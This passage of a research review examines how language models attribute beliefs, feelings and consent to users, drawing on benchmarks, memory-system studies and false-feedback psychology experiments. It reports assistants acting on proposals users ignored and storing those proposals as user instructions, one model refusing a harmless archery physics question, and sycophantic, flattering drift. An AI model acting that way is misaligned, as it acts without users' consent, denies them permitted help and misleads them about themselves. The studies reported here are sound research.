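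Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, using 500 true statements and 500 false ones made by altering details of true statements. Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user stated it in the first person. This was only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models.

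The same models had much less trouble with other people's beliefs. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that newer models acknowledged 95% of a third person's false beliefs, such as "Mary's", but only 62.6% of the user's. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were over 90% and 14.4%, even though it reasons at length before it answers. The models can evidently represent a false belief, but they often fail to do so when the user holds it.

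Denying a belief that the user has stated is a form of over-attribution, even though the model credits the user with too little, because the denial is a claim about the user's mind. If someone says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", a model that answers "no" is claiming that they lack the belief, when the only evidence available is their statement that they have it. Replying that the matter can't be determined is a milder error, because it asserts nothing false about the user, though it ignores what they just said.

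The models' mistake is understandable. In ordinary speech, "I believe the shop is open" is mostly a remark about the shop, and a helpful listener who knows it is closed will say so. But in the first-person task, the question that follows is about the speaker. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) retested this task on ten open-weight models, varying the wording of the belief in 18 ways, and found good evidence that models answer the wrong question.

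In one example, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. When asked whether the user supposes this, Gemma 3 12B correctly noted that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, concluded that the statement was false, and wrongly answered "no".

Nguyen and Salim had another model classify the written reasoning behind 9,000 answers, and about 43% included fact-checking. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The fact-checking may not have caused the errors, because certain wordings could produce both, so the researchers also added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. The table gives the share of false beliefs, or doubts about false claims, that the models correctly confirmed.

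| Wording of the belief | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One sentence removed most of the errors for ordinary belief verbs, so many of the models had the ability but were not using it. The last row fits the same explanation. When users said they seriously doubted a claim, models confirmed the doubt 54% of the time if the claim was true and 69% of the time if it was false. In effect, the models assumed that users held the correct opinion.

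How firmly the user states the belief also matters. The five largest models confirmed at least 73% of false beliefs at every level of stated confidence from 0% to 80%. At "100% confident", their accuracy on false claims dropped by between 18 and 48 percentage points. The models were least likely to accept that a user held a false belief when the user had stated it most firmly, even though a firmer statement is stronger evidence of the belief.

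With the plain wording "I believe", Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged at least 90% of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged about a third. When instructed not to check facts, Qwen acknowledged at least 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently, and each test lasted only one turn.

They also tried a more direct fix, reducing how much the model attended to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. The change did little for the other nine models and made the smallest Llama slightly worse.

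Few people ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, so these tests matter mainly for systems that must track a user's beliefs. A mathematics tutor needs to record that a student thinks a negative times a negative is negative so that it can correct the mistake. A note-taking program should write down what the speaker said. Telling every model to stop checking facts would be a poor remedy, since most users want to know when they are wrong, and sycophantic models already agree too readily. A good reply states the user's belief and corrects it, as in "You believe that people use 10% of their brains, but that's a myth."

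Wording can also lead a model to assume that someone is mistaken when they aren't. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories about what a character knows. Both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story used "John thinks…" than when it described where John looks. This makes sense because speakers often say "he thinks" to hint that he is mistaken. The effect in people was well within the range found across the models, so the statistics of language could account for the human effect. But a user who writes "I think" out of politeness doesn't intend that hint.

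### Agreement that the user never gave

Conversation depends on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share. People build it by checking that they understand each other, for instance by asking what someone meant or waiting for a sign of agreement. A system that skips this check and proceeds as if it had understood the user attributes an intention or a belief to them based on what users usually want.

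In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 reply at the same points in real conversations where human supporters, teachers and fundraisers had replied. The model's replies were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment. In the emotional-support conversations, the human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and clarifying questions in 3%. The model asked follow-up questions in 11% of its turns and never asked for clarification.

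One person in those conversations was leaving for a new job and was sad that friends at work were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 replied that it could understand why the person would feel down. That reply fits the sadness the person had mentioned, but it addresses only that feeling, while the supporter's question allows for the person also being happy to go.

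Logs of ordinary use show the same imbalance. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, and models in 2%. In comparable conversations where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% for users and 2% for the assistant. Models also tended to overuse phrases like "I understand", which imply that they have already checked what the user meant.

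A wrong presumption at the start tends to lead to others. In one set of logs, 12% of users' opening messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, such as the user rewording an earlier request. When a message showed these signs, the next one did too 30% of the time. Part of this may reflect hard requests, which cause trouble however the model responds.

The researchers then gave models the kinds of requests that users had usually needed to correct or expand on. The models asked a suitable question only 2.2% of the time. When no question was needed, they correctly went ahead 96% of the time, so they were treating almost every request as clear. The models in that test, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but newer work suggests the problem persists. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines teamwork in which the AI often failed to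 clarify what it meant even when the human asked, and failed to update its assumptions after the human corrected them. The humans also made less effort when the two sides could not see the same view, so the AI was not responsible for every breakdown.

AI meeting assistants can attribute decisions to a group that never made them. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) collected 1,049 failures by three models acting as meeting assistants. In 141 of them, the assistant made a decision sound more final than it was, and in 42 it misdescribed someone's intentions or reasons. The largest category, with 286 cases, was a confident paraphrase of something ambiguous. The failures came from a deliberate search, so these counts don't measure how often ordinary summaries go wrong. But if a summary changed "we could try June" to "the team agreed on June", a colleague who missed the meeting couldn't detect the error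 from the summary alone.

The most consequential version is assuming consent that the user never gave. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an assistant that has long-term memory. The assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches on the user's behalf. In one history the user accepts, and in another the user changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

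The best combination of model and memory system handled both cases correctly in only 23% of pairs. Not all of the failures were presumptuous, because an assistant that asked permission both times also failed. Chen and colleagues measure presumption more directly by how often an assistant carried out a proposal that the user had ignored, which they call *false common ground*. Qwen3.8-Flash did this 26% of the time with the memory system Mem0 and 34% of the time with another memory system, MemOS.

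The problem worsened when the researchers also showed the model the text of the assistant's own proposals, and the rates rose to 53% and 46%. That text accurately records what the assistant suggested, but not how the user responded. Adding a note of whether the user had accepted raised the share of pairs that Qwen got right from 9% to 34%. When Qwen was given the complete conversation, in which the user's silence was plain, it got only 14% of pairs right.

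Some over-attribution happens when the system writes its memory. Chen and colleagues ran two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that a proposal the agent made and the user ignored could end up in stored memory looking like an instruction from the user. The agent then has a record of a wish the user never expressed, with nothing to show that the idea was its own.

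## How training and conversation turn a guess into an assertion

In March 2026 OpenAI published an example of ChatGPT responding to a worry that the user had never expressed. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new version of the chatbot, compares the old and new models' answers to the same questions. When asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", the older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, began its answer, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you."

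The user had asked for an explanation and had given no sign of feeling broken. Someone who asks this might be hurt, curious or merely fed up with dating apps. The reply treated the user as hurt, without expressing any doubt, and later included the reassurance that none of its explanations made them "unlovable". It ended with sensible questions about the user's age range and what kept going wrong, but these came after the reassurance, too late for the answers to affect it.

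OpenAI conceded that the model's tone could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people on Reddit had said they felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, and some had cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints show that the error annoyed people, but not how common it was, because users who liked the reassurance or didn't notice it had little reason to post.

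The new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, gives a better answer but still makes assumptions. It drops "you're not broken" and says that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because anything is wrong with them. This still responds to a fear the user never expressed, but no longer attributes it to them. The reply then says that, judging by how the user talks about relationships, they usually look for authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. It also says that the user is about to move to New York.

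Nothing in the eight-word question supports either statement. The model may have drawn on earlier conversations or stored memories that could support them well, but OpenAI's post doesn't show whether it had any. If it had none, it made up both the move and the wishes. The user would notice a false claim about moving house at once, but almost anyone would agree that they want respect and depth, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the model had understood this user in particular.

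A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, describes a different fault in the new model. When the user wrote that "some people may" do something, the model would object that this did not apply to everyone. In effect, it attributed a stronger belief to the user than the one they had stated, then corrected it. One person's account cannot show that the new model does this more often than the old one, but it does show that removing a few irritating phrases does not necessarily stop a model from misjudging what users think.

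### What ratings can reward

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, then train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training fully succeeds, the new probability of a reply is

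P(reply) ∝ P₀(reply) × exp(*r* / λ)

where P₀ is its probability before this training and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ lets the reward change the chatbot more.

Under this formula, a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose two replies differ only in whether they open with reassurance, and 55% of raters prefer the one that does. The difference in score is then about 0.2. If the chatbot used the opening 10% of the time before training, it will use it about 45% of the time when λ is 0.1, and about 86% when λ is 0.05. In the second case, most users would get an opening that 45% of raters preferred to do without. These numbers are invented, and real training rarely reaches the optimum, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact values.

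Raters also often judge replies to messages that somebody else wrote. They can tell whether "you're not broken" sounds kind, but not whether the user felt broken. A reward model trained on their choices may therefore learn to reward replies that sound understanding, whether or not they describe the user accurately.

There is good evidence that people like such replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 303 replies by three language models with 290 by people with a background in psychology, all answering Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. The paper also cites two reviews of similar comparisons, one in which all 19 results favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

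The team then divided the replies into ten "tactics", two of which can easily involve inferring mental states. *Paraphrasing* restates something the person said to show understanding, as in "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed". *Validation* reassures people about their feelings or treats those feelings as normal, as in "You're not overreacting". At least 97% of each model's replies contained a paraphrase, and at least 90% contained validation. Only 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, contained a question to the writer.

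The models' replies also followed a predictable order. In the most common pattern, the model may first express sympathy, and then it alternates paraphrase and validation. It may add encouragement before moving on to advice or information. This pattern matched 88–92% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version matched 83–90% of the models' replies and covered most of the text in those replies. In a second study, with 1,000 posts and newer models including GPT-4o, paraphrase and validation were again almost universal, although the models gave less advice.

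GPT-5.2's answer about San Francisco also begins with validation before giving information. The model may have learned to open this way and supplied a feeling because the user had not mentioned one. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not test this. They prompted the models to be supportive, the posts came from people who wanted support, and the tactic labels do not record whether a paraphrase was accurate. The study also compares finished replies, not training methods, so it cannot show that ratings produced the pattern. OpenAI does not say in its announcement what caused GPT-5.2's tone.

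Ratings may also overstate how welcome this style is in an actual product. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people find the same reply less empathic when told an AI wrote it. ChatGPT's users know from the start that an AI is writing the replies.

### Safety training and the habit of finding problems

Training a model to notice danger could have a similar effect. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. In its example, a user asked for help with "trajectory calculations for a really long-distance archery scenario". The model replied that it could not help anyone hit a real target at long range, offered to use fictional numbers instead, and asked only at the end whether the question was about a game, a story or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant responded to the same request by asking for the arrow's mass and the bow's draw weight.

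People shoot arrows at distant targets for sport, so an interest in accuracy is poor evidence of a wish to hurt anyone. The old model's refusal makes sense only as a precaution against a harmful intention, though it never accused the user of having one. Like a response to a doubtful crisis alarm, the precaution could still be worthwhile if it did little harm, but here it left the user without a direct answer to a physics question.

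The same pressure might explain the unwanted reassurance. GPT-5.2 followed OpenAI's work in 2025 on recognising distress, and a model trained to respond carefully to people in trouble may respond the same way to people who aren't. The timing fits, but OpenAI made many other changes between versions that could also be the cause. A proper test would compare two copies of a model that differ only in their safety training, using questions from people who are not distressed.

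The most relevant evidence on over-reading symptoms comes from smaller models, and it partly counts against this explanation. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examines 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits concern how a clinician behaves towards a patient, including premature reassurance, excessive validation and over-pathologizing (treating ordinary experience as a sign of illness).

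For each trait, the researchers instructed the model to give some answers that showed it and others that did not. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, called a *persona vector*, is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the trait. They then added increasing multiples of the vector to that activity while the model answered new questions. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, including its own answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait *natural* if its score averaged at least 70 without the vector and rose by no more than 10 points with it. They called a trait *steerable* if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points.

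Six clinician traits were natural in both models, including empathy and epistemic humility (a willingness to admit uncertainty). A psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable. The psychologist judged ten other traits undesirable, including over-pathologizing, premature reassurance and excessive validation, and none of the ten was natural in either model. Ordinary training had apparently not made these faults the models' usual behaviour.

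However, a trait that scores 50 is not natural by this definition, and an answer with that score may still contain an unwelcome diagnosis. Both models are also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT. The vectors could amplify most of the undesirable traits, so the models can show them even though they normally don't. Further training might strengthen such a trait by accident, for example by rewarding concern whether or not the user needed it. This is conjecture, because Zeng and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly rather than training them on ratings.

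### Instructions to please the user

Instructions can raise the rate of attribution without any new training. In the simulated conversations described at the start of this reference, Yan and colleagues gave the same models three sets of instructions. The neutral assistant was to be plain, competent and polite. The sycophantic assistant was to put the user's comfort and self-image first, accept the user's views and keep the conversation going. The prosocial assistant was to help users manage without the assistant and ask about the people and resources they already had.

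The labels record who attributes a mental state to whom, so unlike earlier measures of humanlike language, they can distinguish an assistant that claims to have feelings from one that tells users what they feel.

The sycophantic instructions raised the share of assistant messages that attributed a mental state to the user by 11.1 percentage points compared with the neutral instructions (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 15.7). The prosocial instructions raised it by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.5). The share across all conversations was about 75%, so it must have been a little under 70% for the neutral assistant.

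The effect on sycophancy varied widely between models. The instructions raised the share by 29.7 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only 3.0 to 4.5 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of these models changed.

These increases may not reflect more over-attribution, because the labels also count attributions that the user's words support. When the researchers described a simulated user as prone to worry, the assistants attributed mental states to that user 7.7 points more often. Such users probably mentioned more worries, and acknowledging a stated worry is not over-attribution. This explains the effect of the assistants' instructions less well, since the simulated users had the same descriptions in all three conditions. But the users could have responded to a flattering assistant by saying more about themselves.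 A follow-up could check each attribution against the user's earlier messages and count only the unsupported ones.

The prosocial result suggests that flattery is not the only cause. An assistant that asks about a user's friends to make the user less dependent on it will also say more about what the user needs or can manage. Telling a model to care about its users may therefore increase unsupported attributions unless the developer also tells it what to do when it has little evidence.

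### Asking again without new evidence

A guess can also become firmer during a conversation. Fong and colleagues studied this with the 604 ambiguous encounters described earlier. In one, a friend tells the narrator in a flat voice to be proud of an achievement, then turns back to her drink. The friend might be sincere but tired, or envious.

Each of the eight models answered four requests about every encounter, and the user never added a fact about the encounter along the way. The user first asked for as many plausible explanations as possible. Next, the user said they kept replaying the encounter and asked what the model thought explained the other person's behaviour. In the third request, the user said they still felt unsettled and asked again. In the fourth, they said they needed a clear answer before they could stop thinking about it.

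Another language model labelled each explanation as possible, likely or highly certain. It also recorded whether the explanation was favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the narrator. "She wanted to help you" is favourable, "She resented you" is unfavourable, and "She felt overwhelmed" is neutral. The researchers combined the two labels into one score for each reply:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *v*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

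*N* is the number of explanations in the reply. For each explanation, *v* is 1 if it is favourable to the narrator, 0 if neutral and −1 if unfavourable. *c* is 1/3 for possible, 2/3 for likely and 1 for highly certain. The researchers report the score as a percentage from −100% to +100%.

If a reply says that the friend was probably pleased for you, might have been tired, and might have been envious, the three explanations have values of 2/3, 0 and −1/3, which average to a score of about +11%. If the model's next reply leaves out envy and keeps the other two unchanged, the score rises to about +33%. A higher score can therefore mean that the model has become more confident or more flattering, or that it has stopped mentioning an unwelcome possibility.

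The table shows the averages for narrators who had not mentioned any symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

| | First request | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 94% | 54% | 74% | 61% |
| Likely | 2% | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| Highly certain | 5% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Certainty-weighted score | +3.8% | +16.4% | +9.7% | +17.7% |

Most of the increase in certainty was from "possible" to "likely", and it happened as soon as the request changed from listing explanations to choosing among them. A model that answers "What do you think explains this?" with its preferred explanation is doing what the user asked. The share of "likely" explanations then fell between the second request and the fourth. The share of high-certainty explanations was, on average, the same at the end as at the start, although it rose from 2% to 18% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7% to 14% in Nemotron-3-Super.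 In the other six models, it was about 2% or lower by the end.

The table alone therefore gives weak evidence that repetition makes models more certain. Fong and colleagues made a better comparison, between answers to the final request with and without the earlier exchanges. The answers after a conversation were more certain, more favourable to the narrator and more often emotionally supportive. Since the final request was the same, the earlier exchanges must have made the difference.

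The shift toward flattering explanations is also easier to see than the change in certainty. Between the first and last requests, the share of explanations favourable to the narrator rose from 18% to 37%, and the share of unfavourable ones fell from 10% to 7%. The final certainty-weighted score was even higher for narrators who had described depression (+20.0%) or social anxiety (+23.4%), although a narrator's anxiety is not evidence of whether a friend was sincere.

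The researchers suggest that the models treated repeated requests as dissatisfaction with an uncertain answer and became more reassuring, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the models were also inferring what the user wanted, and wanting a clear answer is not the same as wanting a pleasant one. Another possibility is that a model treats its own earlier explanation as support for the next one, which would be a form of the double counting that affected the medication robot.

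Most of these explanations concern the other person's mind, so the results don't directly show that models become surer about what their users feel. The same thing could happen if a user kept asking "Why do I feel so flat lately?" and the model went from offering several causes to favouring one. But users can reject a claim about their own feelings, while a narrator can't easily check whether a friend was envious. That should make errors about users easier to correct, but only if the user notices them and trusts their own judgement over the model's. The increase in emotional support shouldn't count as over-attribution, because by the end the user had said they felt unsettled.

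### How memory turns an inference into a fact

Within one conversation, a user can see a wrong guess and object to it. *Long-term memory*, a feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can carry the guess into later conversations, where its origin is no longer visible. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, stores them as text, and places them in the model's instructions at the start of each new conversation.

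*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes two steps that are often both called "memory". In the first, a system extracts an explicit fact from a message. In the second, it derives a broader attribute from such facts, using outside knowledge about what people are usually like. From the question about San Francisco, a system might store "asked about dating in San Francisco" in the first step and "is lonely" in the second. If it saves both as plain sentences in one list, a later model cannot distinguish what the user supplied from what the system inferred.

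*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Of all the memories, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had provided. The other 16%, an average of about four per user, are not necessarily false. But the ungrounded share may be higher among psychological memories, because a memory about someone's diet is easier to ground than one about their self-esteem. If all the ungrounded memories were psychological, they would make up about 31% of the psychological ones.

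Revising an accurate memory can also make it less accurate. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in several memory systems, describes a case where Mem0 had correctly recorded that a user had opened their own car maintenance shop. Mem0 later rewrote the entry to say that the user had opened a shop, which was a dream and took a lot of hard work. The new entry kept the feelings about the shop but not what kind of shop it was. Updates can also remove a statement's date or source, and both matter for mental states. "Felt anxious before Tuesday's exam" describes a mood that has probably passed, but without the exam and the date it becomes a description of the person.

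In the closest test of a guess becoming a stored fact, Chen and colleagues found that an ignored proposal could end up in an agent's memory looking like the user's own instruction. When the two complete agents they tested, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored such a proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time, depending on the agent and the model. With memory on, the agents acted on ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often.

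Users ignore assistants' suggestions fairly often: in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that 24% of the assistant's proposals got no response. They also found that agents behaved much the same after silence as after implicit acceptance. A guess about the user's emotions is a similar case. An assistant says "It sounds like you're lonely", the user asks about something else, and the system later summarises the conversation. However, the study did not test whether agents store emotional guesses in the same way as proposals.

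Memory systems are only part of the cause. When the researchers gave models the full conversation history, the models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if someone had proposed it and the user had ignored the proposal than if nobody had proposed it. An assistant's earlier remark about a user's feelings might likewise influence its later replies just by being in the conversation, even if the system never saves it as a memory.

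Recording where each item came from helps. The researchers added a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and had the agent check it before consequential actions. With the memory system LangMem, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% in one model and from 30% to 9% in another. A memory of a mental state could similarly record whether the user said it or the assistant guessed it, and when.

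### When memories intrude on later answers

Even an accurate memory can lead to a wrong inference about what the user wants now. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern sound, and the assistant recommends fast tracks, which the user likes but doesn't want at bedtime. Researchers call this kind of error *over-personalization*, meaning the use of personal information where it is unnecessary, distracting or intrusive.

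Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for two ways that stored memories can distort answers. In *cross-domain leakage*, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. In *memory-induced sycophancy*, a stored belief or trait makes the model agree with the user when the question calls for a neutral answer. The median model failed on 53% of the leakage cases and 97% of the sycophancy cases. The researchers worded the sycophancy questions neutrally, so the pressure to agree came from the memories, not the user's message.

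The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, checked the best ones on other models, and had people review the results for realism. This method finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting failure rates do not show how often users encounter them in ordinary use. The benchmark also includes 100 cases in which the model should use a memory, so a model that ignored memory altogether could not do well overall. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best at using relevant memories.

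Memory-induced sycophancy is especially hard for a user to detect when the stored belief was a guess. Suppose a system wrongly records that someone distrusts conventional medicine. When they later ask how well a treatment works, the answer may play down the evidence to suit a view they don't hold. The assumption doesn't appear in the answer, so the user can't see that it needs correcting unless they can inspect the system's memory.

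*OP-Bench* (2026) also counts repetition as a fault, such as when an assistant keeps bringing up the same personal detail. In tests of 30 configurations of models and memory systems, adding memory lowered benchmark scores by 26% to 61%. The models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the user's current question, which may partly explain why an old inference can outweigh what someone has just said. The conversations were synthetic, and real users may write in ways that make it more obvious when a memory is irrelevant.

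Simple fixes have helped only a little so far. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested grouping memories by topic instead of giving the model one long list. The best version reduced leakage by an average of 8.8% across seven models without making the answers less useful. Grouping may help a model treat a note about a divorce as irrelevant to a tax question, but it can't show that the note was originally a guess.

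*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows users replies that use their memories in different ways, collects their preferences, and trains a reward model to judge whether and how a memory should affect an answer. The raters judge the use of memory directly, which ordinary comparisons of replies don't isolate. But they may still prefer a flattering description of themselves to an accurate one, in which case the reward model would learn that preference too.

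## What wrong attributions do to users' feelings, trust and behaviour

When a system wrongly tells someone what they feel, the person may believe it and start to feel differently, or may only describe the same feeling in new words. People who notice the mistake may trust the system less, tell it less or stop using it, as some did when they cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-5.2's unwanted reassurance.

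Psychologists have studied acceptance since the 1960s by giving people false information about themselves. This has an advantage over studying a real product, because if participants come to agree with feedback that the experimenter made up, the feedback's accuracy can't be the reason.

### False heartbeats

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of semi-nude women while they listened to a recorded heartbeat. He told some that the sound was their own heart and others that it was only noise. The beat sped up, slowed down or stayed steady. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in their systematic review, *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, that the men who thought they were hearing their own hearts rated the pictures higher. A quickening beat also raised the ratings more than a slowing one.

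Valins argued that believing one's heartbeat is changing is enough to affect behaviour, whether or not it is. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) describes three experiments that tested this claim. Men who thought they were hearing their own heartbeat again gave higher ratings when it quickened than when it stayed steady. Men who thought they were hearing unrelated sounds gave similar ratings at every speed. However, when the researchers told another group to pay attention to the unrelated sounds, those men also gave higher ratings when the beat quickened. Some of the effect may therefore come from paying attention to a sound that speeds up, without any belief about one's heart.

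Three more studies in the review compared only quickening and steady beats, and ratings were higher with the quickening beat in all three. In one, participants' real heart rates also changed more with the quickening beat, so the false information may have become partly true.

The evidence on fear is more mixed. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* reports a partial replication of an experiment in which people looked at slides of snakes while hearing a false heartbeat that suggested they weren't afraid. The replication also included a group whose feedback suggested that snakes did affect them and a group that received no treatment. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. Someone who fears snakes has good reason to doubt a recording that suggests otherwise, whereas people may have no firm opinion of a photograph they have just seen.

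False feedback can also change what people believe about something other than themselves. Beck and Davis (1982), in *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance upon Belief Acceptance*, showed smokers and non-smokers an anti-smoking message with invented readings of their heart rate. People accepted the message more when the readings indicated a stronger reaction. They seem to have treated their supposed reaction as evidence about the message.

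Participants in all these experiments may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) examined this explanation in four experiments in *False physiological feedback and emotion*. Five seconds of feedback still changed how attractive people found the slides, although earlier researchers had considered that too short for viewers to search a picture for the cause of their apparent arousal. The result fits the explanation because people can quickly guess what an experimenter wants. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot "yes, I suppose I'm anxious" may only be going along with what it said.

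Most of the 25 studies that Sun and colleagues reviewed found a significant effect on emotion. But the reviewers rated only four of the studies as good, and most had between 30 and 60 participants, mainly students. The studies are reasonable evidence that false feedback can change what people report feeling, but weaker evidence about why this happens.

### Calming people with a slower pulse

Later researchers used false heartbeats to help people. In 2016 Jean Costa and colleagues had 67 students give a presentation. One group felt no vibration, and another felt a vibration that followed their real pulse. Two more groups felt 60 beats a minute, which the researchers presented to one group as their own pulse and did not explain to the other. Sun and colleagues report that students told that the slow beat was their own pulse were less anxious than those who felt no vibration (p = 0.014) and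 those who felt their real pulse (p = 0.018). A p-value of 0.014 means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time if the vibration had no effect.

The researchers misled only one of the two groups that felt 60 beats, so comparing those groups would show whether the students' belief mattered. The review does not list a significant difference between them.

Other studies suggest that a rhythm can change how people feel even if they don't believe it is their own heartbeat. In *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention*, researchers warned participants that the pulse on their wrist might not be their own. Those who felt a slower pulse still reported less anxiety than people who felt none. Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found that fast heartbeat-like sounds and vibrations can raise anxiety and heart rate. *Wearables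 in ADHD* summarises an eight-week trial with 49 young adults, in which vibrations linked to the wearer's heart rate worked no better than fixed ones, although anxiety fell in both groups.

Spoken comments are closer to what a chatbot offers. In another study from the review, researchers gave men false comments about how aroused their bodies were during a public-speaking task. Men who heard reassuring comments reported the least anxiety and those who heard alarming ones the most, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Yet the reassured men's heart rates changed the most (p = 0.03). A company that tested the reassurance by asking the men how they felt would have missed this change.

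### Accepting a label for an ambiguous signal

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) tests more directly whether people accept a label. The researchers showed 64 people readings from a sensor that measures how well skin conducts electricity. They told one group that the readings were a sign of being "alert and engaged", told another that they were a sign of being "stressed", and gave a third no label. People's judgments of their own emotions shifted significantly with the label. Some set aside their own view because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

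Skin conductance rises with many kinds of arousal, so it can't by itself distinguish eagerness from worry. The label added that distinction, so it was an unsupported attribution even if the sensor worked perfectly. Many people may not realise how limited such sensors are. In a survey of 188 people for the same paper, many respondents expected automatic emotion tracking to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

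People can find even a random system convincing. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent emotional events. As they wrote, a meter on the screen appeared to show how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

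Several users tested the meter by typing happy or sad words and watching it move. This should have revealed the meter's flaws, but they explained the mismatches away. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought their writing deserved a 3, but the meter gave it a 1. They explained that their week had been emotionally hard but that they had mostly written about minor issues, as if the meter had detected how they really felt despite what they wrote. A user who reasons like this can't catch the system's mistakes, because they take even a mismatch as a sign that it is perceptive.

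The sample is tiny, and Springer and colleagues used the first four people mainly to fix problems with the design. The drift also gave the meter a fair chance of moving in the right direction, so a rating of "slightly accurate" was sometimes reasonable. Still, their result fits an earlier one from KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts and let them correct its description. Users hesitated to correct it even when they disagreed with it, and one said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am".

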